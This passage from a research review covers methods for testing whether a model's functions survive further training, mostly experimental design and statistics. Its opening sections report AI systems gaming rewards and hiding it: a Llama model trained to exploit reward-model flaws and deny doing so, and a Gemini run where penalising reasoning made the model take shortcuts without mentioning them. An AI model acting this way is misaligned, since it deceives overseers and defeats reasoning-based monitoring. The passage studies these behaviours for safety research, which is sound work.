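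Honesty therefore held up well while the answers deteriorated, but this was joint training, which rewarded honesty throughout. Barak and colleagues want to keep rewarding it by adding confessions to all of a model's RL tasks, which is possible because the judge does not need to know the right answer. OpenAI mentions a control model trained without confessions but gives no figure for how training with confessions affected answer quality on the main task.

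### A separate honest persona

An adapter can prevent any such side effect. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an "honest persona" in an adapter that stays off while the model writes its answer. The adapter then switches on, and the persona reviews the answer and passes or fails it. Because the adapter is off when the model answers users, training it cannot change those answers.

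They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and never admit it. One flaw was a supposed preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. An outside reader would have no reason to suspect such details.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
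| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The persona's reviews often named the invented flaw. A second version did almost as well, even though its training examples excluded reward hacking and related topics. Training the model to deny its behaviour had evidently hidden the relevant knowledge without erasing it.

These results are the best from two to four instructions per version, and Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once. The persona also generalised poorly to one kind of dishonesty, made-up statistics, unless its training included examples of it. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent an invented figure as false when writing it.

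Although the adapter protects the answers from the persona, later training of the main model could make the persona fail, like a frozen expert, even with its own weights intact. The persona takes the main model's internal signals as input, and further training would change them. Dietz and colleagues trained the persona last, so their results do not show how quickly it would fail.

### When training penalises the admission

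*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

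A model can avoid a penalty of this kind by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it is often easier. Its reports then become less honest because the objective directly rewards the omission, just as harmful fine-tuning examples weaken refusal because they reward compliance.

Incidental interference, unlike direct pressure, could make reports worse even if no reward depended on them, because training on something else had changed the weights that produce them. The damage would probably include random errors, such as confessions to things the model had not done, as well as missing admissions. Replay or a KL penalty might prevent this damage. Direct pressure comes from the reward, which neither method addresses, so the obvious remedy there is to stop penalising admissions.

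Neither the Gemini case nor OpenAI's weak-judge experiment isolates incidental interference. To do that, developers would have to train a model to confess, switch off the honesty reward, keep training the model's answers and measure how long its confessions stay accurate.

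## How should an experiment test whether a function survives?

An experiment on confessions would use the same design as one on any other function. Researchers first choose the function and a test set, then find the component that performs it, then write down their hypothesis and thresholds. They then train copies of the model under different conditions and score both the function and the component at many checkpoints. The order matters because someone who has seen the results can usually find a test or threshold that makes the function seem to survive.

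The example here is whether training on Python code damages subject-verb agreement.

### Decide what counts before training

The test should score each sentence separately, so that guessing gets 50%. Researchers need separate sets of sentences to find the component, to protect the function during training and to calculate the final score. Otherwise the model might stay accurate on the protected examples but not on others, as in the colour experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points for a test of 400 sentences and 0.75 points for a test of 1,600.

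An experiment should also estimate the noise in its search for the component. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", through the pretraining of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each element, Wilam listed the 5% of neurons that responded most to it, then repeated this with a second set of prompts generated in the same way. The two lists typically shared 84% of their neurons, so a 16% difference between two checkpoints would be no more than noise.

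Wilam expected most of the 169 lists to settle at some point in training, and recorded a hash of the analysis plan so that any later change to it could be detected. None of the lists settled. To check whether the method could have missed it, Wilam added artificial settling to the real measurements. The method detected over 99% of the abrupt cases but none of the gradual ones in the second half of training, so the negative result doesn't rule out gradual settling in that period. In the agreement experiment, researchers could halve the component's output in a copy of the model and check that their scores reflect the damage.

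A hypothesis for that experiment might be that after 2,000 steps of training on Python, accuracy falls by less than 5 points and the component keeps at least half of its effect. Both thresholds are judgements about how much damage would matter.

### The training arms

All five arms start from the same trained model.

| Arm | Training data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | Agreement sentences | Changes that happen without Python |
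| Joint | Agreement sentences and Python | Harm while the model still trains on the function |
| Sequential | Python | Harm once that training has stopped |
| Neutral | Unrelated data, with the same number of steps and size of update | Harm from changing the weights at all |
| Protected | Python, with the component shielded | Whether shielding the component saves the function |

The joint arm should get as many agreement sentences as the function-only arm. If both arms use batches of 64 and half of each joint batch is Python, the joint model is trained on half as many, which could lower its score even if training on Python doesn't interfere with agreement.

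Neutral data are hard to find. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Nadaf measured how well the first training step on a dataset lined up with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary chat and 0.032 for insecure code that no longer matched its prompts. For a random direction it was about 0.000003. Data that look harmless can therefore push on a function as hard as the suspected cause, so it is safer to run the neutral arm with two quite different datasets, such as tables of numbers and shuffled Python.

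The neutral arm also has to change the weights by a similar amount. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) rescaled its control gradient to the same average size as the real one, so that a difference in size could not be mistaken for the effect under study. Steps of equal size can still move the weights different distances overall, because successive steps partly cancel and the amount of cancellation varies. Wilam measured this in one layer, over spans of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Early in training, the weights moved 65% as far as independent steps would have taken them, and late in training only 30% as far. Researchers should match the length of each step and also report how far the weights end up from where they started.

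The protected arm needs a control in which researchers protect the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. *Navigating by Old Maps* trained only the 800 components that a circuit search had linked to arithmetic and froze everything else. The model did better than with full fine-tuning, but it did about as well when the researchers trained 800 random components instead. Most of the benefit evidently came from training fewer weights.

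Researchers should try the same number of learning rates for each arm and choose the one that scores best on the data the arm trains on. Choosing by how well the function survives would favour settings that barely train the model. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) met a version of this problem in *Affect and Effect*, where they trained a small network to recognise emotions from brain recordings (EEG), one person after another. In one dataset, accuracy on a person's recordings later fell by an average of 52 points without protection and 24 points with elastic weight consolidation, but final accuracy over all the people rose only from 30% to 35%. Part of the apparent protection came from the network learning less about each person in the first place, so it had less to forget. It is therefore best to compare arms both after the same number of steps and at the same loss on Python.

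Researchers should also vary the weight on the Python loss, for example from a quarter to four times the weight on the agreement loss. If training on Python causes the damage, a higher weight should usually cause more of it. Repeating the experiment at three or more model sizes, with the learning rate tuned at each, would show whether the function survives better in larger models.

Checkpoints should be closest together at the start, because a function can collapse and partly return within a few hundred steps. Individual components can also drop out and return. In Wilam's study, 57% of the neurons that dropped off an element's list later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were also off the list at that moment. If checkpoints are further apart later in training, researchers should compare changes over equal numbers of steps. Otherwise, the function will seem to change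 faster because more training separates the measurements.

### Two retention scores

Behavioural retention is the share of above-chance performance that remains:

(accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Component retention is the share of the component's effect that remains, where the effect is the drop in accuracy when researchers ablate the component:

(drop from ablation after) / (drop from ablation before)

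Suppose accuracy on agreement falls from 90% to 86% after training on Python. Behavioural retention is (86 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 36/40, or 90%. Before the training, ablating the component lowered accuracy from 90% to 55%, a drop of 35 points. Afterwards, ablating it lowers accuracy from 86% to 80%, a drop of 6 points, so component retention is 6/35, or 17%. The model still performs the function but relies much less on the old component, which suggests that the function moved.

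The experiment should subtract the drop from ablating random sets of the same size from both drops. If ablating a random set causes a 2-point drop in each model, component retention becomes 4/33, or 12%. One random set is too few, because some will contain important components by chance. Wilam compared each list with 320 random sets.

The ratio is unreliable when the original effect is small. If ablation first lowered accuracy by 2 points and later by 1, the effect might seem to have halved, though both drops could be noise. Nadaf's rule is to report a ratio only when the confidence interval for the original effect excludes zero.

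Rojas Nunez and colleagues used a different ratio, the circuit's performance on its own divided by the full model's. This ratio can stay high despite damage if both scores fall together. For example, a full model at 55% and a circuit at 52% give a ratio of 0.95, although both are close to guessing. Subtracting the 50% chance level from each score first gives 2/5, or 0.4.

### Reading the scores together

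| | Component keeps its effect | Component loses its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour kept | The function probably stayed in place. | The function probably moved. Search for the circuit again. |
| Behaviour lost | The function may be masked, or another part of the circuit may have failed. Patch in the other parts from the old model. | The function may be erased. Search again, then compare relearning with a control model. |

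Wilam's study clearly shows a function moving to different neurons. For 16 of the Python elements, the grammar sometimes determines the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". The loss on those tokens stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the neurons responsible for predicting them kept changing until the end. In the final model, ablating the neurons identified at the end of training raised the loss by 0.40 more than ablating a random set. Ablating the neurons identified at the 4% point raised it by only 0.14 more, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so these earlier neurons were no longer clearly more important than random ones.

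This happened during ordinary pretraining, without a change of objective. *Navigating by Old Maps* also found that circuits shifted during fine-tuning on a single task, even when the model could already do it perfectly. Low component retention after training on Python is therefore not, by itself, evidence of interference. If retention also fell to 20% in the function-only arm, training on Python would account for very little of the fall to 17%.

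Researchers should search for the circuit again whenever component retention falls below the threshold. They should also do so at the end of the function-only and neutral arms, regardless of retention, to provide a baseline. Each new search should use the same method and sentences as the first. If a search found another attention head, and ablating that head lowered accuracy from 86% to 58% in the trained model but only from 90% to 88% in the original, that would be good evidence that the function moved there. The head was probably not a strong backup in the original model, because ablating the old component there left accuracy close to chance.

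Ablation reveals little about whether a component still works once the model has lost the behaviour. If accuracy has already fallen to 54%, removing even an intact component can lower it by only about 4 points, to chance. Researchers can instead copy the component's new weights into the original model. If accuracy there stays near 90%, the component still works and the failure comes from another part of the trained model. If accuracy falls, they can try the reverse and put the old weights into the trained model. If this restores accuracy, damage to the component caused the failure.

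### Is gradient interference the cause?

An experiment can start by measuring how much the two tasks' gradients conflict on the weights that matter to both, since an average over the whole network can hide the conflict. Peire and colleagues did this for pairs of people in their EEG study. They ranked the weights by importance for each person, then calculated the cosine between the two people's gradients on the weights in the top 5% for both, on those in the top 20% for both, and on all weights. The gradients still conflicted with elastic weight consolidation. Huang and colleagues also compared gradients only on selected neurons.

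Such a measurement can be misleading because larger cosines arise by chance when there are fewer weights, typically about 0.2 for 25 weights and 0.01 for 10,000. The ranking can also pick out noisy weights. Elastic weight consolidation usually scores a weight by its average squared gradient, which equals the square of its average gradient plus the gradient's variance. A weight whose gradient is always 2 scores 4, while one whose gradient averages zero with a standard deviation of 3 scores 9, although it has no consistent effect. It is therefore better to choose the weights by ablation and check that repeating this on a second set of examples gives mostly the same ones.

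To show that the conflict causes damage, researchers have to remove it and see whether the function survives. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the agreement loss and the Python loss with respect to the component's weights. When the two conflict, the harmful part of g_B lies along g_A, and researchers can remove it by applying PCGrad's projection to g_B alone. They then update the component's weights with the altered gradient and all other weights with the ordinary Python gradient. They use the agreement sentences only to calculate g_A, never as training data.

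A control run should remove a part of g_B that is as long as the harmful part but lies along a random direction. This direction should be at the same angle to g_B as the harmful part, because an unconstrained random direction would be nearly perpendicular to g_B, and removing the part of g_B along it would change almost nothing. Suppose g_B has length 10 and its cosine with g_A is −0.1. The harmful part then has length 1, and removing it shortens g_B to 9.95. The control removal shortens g_B by the same amount but takes away only about 1% of the first-order harm to agreement.

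Researchers should remove the harmful part of the gradient before the optimiser uses it. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, tested whether a small transformer needed three directions that seemed important for learning modular addition. When Xu removed them from the update calculated by the optimiser AdamW, the model generalised after 2,758 steps instead of 3,342. Removing them from the gradient before AdamW used it made almost no difference (3,300 steps against 3,358), so the first result came from the way AdamW stores and rescales gradients.

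Xu's random control was just as important. Training the attention weights in only the three chosen directions made learning 2.2 times as fast, but training them in three random directions made it 2.4 times as fast. The speedup is therefore not evidence that the chosen directions drive learning.

An optimiser can also bring back some of the harm, because it rescales each entry of the gradient afterwards. Researchers should therefore record g_A·d for the updates the model actually receives and confirm that it is lower in the targeted run than in the control.

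Suppose accuracy starts at 90% and falls to 70% in the sequential arm, to 84% when researchers remove the harmful part, and to 71% when they remove the random part. The targeted removal saves 14 of the 20 lost points and the control saves one, so interference on the component's weights probably caused about 13 points of the drop. If both removals saved 14 points, smaller updates would better explain the saved accuracy.

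A failure to save anything would be harder to interpret. The harm could come from other weights, such as earlier layers that supply the component's inputs. It could also come from curvature, because if the model has already learned agreement well, g_A starts close to zero, which leaves little to remove and makes its direction noisy. In Nadaf's experiments, removing a small set of directions from the model's internal signals during fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. Removing the chosen directions from the weight gradients instead left the rate at about 27%, so a researcher who had tried only that method would have concluded that the directions did not matter.

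The successful removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The results of every protected run should therefore include how much the model improved on Python.

Researchers can also vary where they remove the conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) removed conflicts separately within each module during reinforcement learning, then left out one family of modules at a time. Leaving out any family hurt chat performance, and leaving out the attention or normalisation layers also hurt mathematics. If the same happened with Python and agreement, shielding one component would protect only part of the function.

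### Other causes of the same drop

Output format can look like a lost function. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, split the loss on an old task into two parts:

−log P(right answer) = −log P(right answer, given one of the old answers) − log P(any old answer)

The first part rises when the model confuses the old answers with each other, and the second rises when it stops giving any of them. Suppose the correct verb is "are", and the model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 and "is" 0.05 before training on Python, then 0.030 and 0.001 afterwards. The correct verb's share of their combined probability has risen from 92% to 97%, but the model now almost never writes either verb.

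Researchers should score a model's answers twice, once against every possible word and once against only the original options. Ruscio and colleagues trained three small language models to classify the sentiment of short texts and then to classify news by topic. In all 18 runs, the models gave less total probability to the sentiment labels after the second task, but in 16 they became better at telling those labels apart. In three runs with Pythia-410m, sentiment accuracy fell to zero when any word counted as an answer but was 63%, 78% and 81% when the researchers compared only the two labels. Scoring against every word can therefore hide an ability that survives, while comparing only a few options can hide a loss. For example, the agreement test compares only "is" with "are", so it would miss a model that had begun to continue every sentence with code.

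Momentum, the running average of earlier gradients that many optimisers add to each step, is another possible cause. Ruscio and colleagues found that older gradients from the new task tended to push probability away from the old answers, while the newest ones pushed it back. Resetting the average while keeping the first step the same length lowered the loss on the old task 32 steps later in all six models they trained with Adam. For Pythia, though, most of the benefit disappeared when they compared models with the same loss on the new task. All arms of an experiment should start with the same optimiser state, or differences in momentum could look like differences between objectives.

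Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it can weaken a component that gets no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by a hundred-thousandth of its size per step, or about 10% over 10,000 steps. The neutral arm has the same decay, so it should show the same shrinkage. A sequential run without decay would directly test whether decay weakens the component.

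A component, such as a frozen expert, can also fail because its inputs have changed. Researchers can check for this by giving it the inputs it received in the original model.

### How many training runs?

Two runs of the same arm give different results because of the random seed, which determines things like the order of the data. The number of runs therefore matters more than the number of test sentences once the test is reasonably large. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared a reinforcement learning algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each side, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

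To detect a drop of size Δ when results within an arm have a standard deviation of σ, the number of seeds per arm is roughly

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. For a drop of 5 points and a standard deviation of 4, this gives 2 × 16 × 7.84/25, or 10.0 seeds per arm. Estimating the standard deviation from the same runs adds about one, so researchers need about 11. They should compare the arms with Welch's t-test, which allows the arms to have different standard deviations.

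Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Researchers can start from several independently trained models, run a copy of each in every arm, and analyse the differences between copies of the same model. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the differences have a standard deviation of 4 and eight pairs are enough. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating this standard deviation from a pilot of about ten seeds. Starting from several models also makes the result apply to more than one of them. Using the same seed number in two arms may do little to correlate their results, because different data can quickly make the runs diverge.

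A small pilot often underestimates the standard deviation. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an unlucky pilot of five runs would lead researchers to plan for 7 seeds when they need 17. They recommend pilots of at least 20 runs, which take a lot of compute for language models. To use less compute, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, suggest running a pilot of about five runs per arm and planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance. If such a pilot gave a standard deviation of 4, the 80% upper bound on the standard deviation would be about 5.3, and researchers would plan for about 19 seeds per arm instead of 11.

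Five arms with 11 seeds each take 55 runs, and varying the loss weight or model size adds more. A reasonable compromise is to choose one main comparison in advance, such as sequential against neutral training, and give it the full number of seeds. The other conditions can use fewer because they are meant only to show a trend. If researchers test every pair of arms, they need a stricter significance level, since each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

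### Claiming that a function survived

An equivalence test can show that a function survived, because it requires evidence that any drop is small. Researchers choose a margin in advance and claim preservation only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3.5 to +1 would pass, but one from −7 to +3 would not, even though it includes zero. The lack of a statistically significant drop is not enough to show survival, because an experiment with three seeds would miss most drops.

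Knopov and Shvai applied this equivalence test to an earlier study by Knopov, which had compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' scores differed by only 0.006, within the margin of 0.01. But the runs varied so much that the study had only about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence even if the methods were identical, and it needed 12 runs per method.

The margin in that study was about 1.25 times the standard deviation. The agreement experiment has the same ratio, with a margin of 5 points and a standard deviation of 4 points, so it would also need 12 seeds per arm. The table gives the number of seeds needed for other sizes, again with a standard deviation of 4 points and 80% power. Knopov and Shvai advise against using fewer than five runs for an equivalence test.

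| Drop or margin | Seeds per arm to detect the drop | Seeds per arm to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 5 |
| 5 points | 11 | 12 |
| 2.5 points | 42 | 45 |

The equivalence figures assume that training on Python does no harm. If it lowers agreement by 2.8 points, which is still inside the 5-point margin, researchers would need about 42 seeds per arm to show that the drop is acceptable. A one-sided test, which rules out a large drop but allows any improvement, needs fewer seeds, about nine when there is no true difference. It also fits the question better, since an improvement in agreement would not be a problem.

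The result depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of routing designs. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. The study also included a router that was meant to fail the test. Its loss differed from that of the best of the other designs by 0.033 (interval 0.025 to 0.041), so it failed at both margins, but it would have passed at 0.05, the widest margin in the study. Including a model with known damage in the agreement experiment would similarly show if the margin is too wide.
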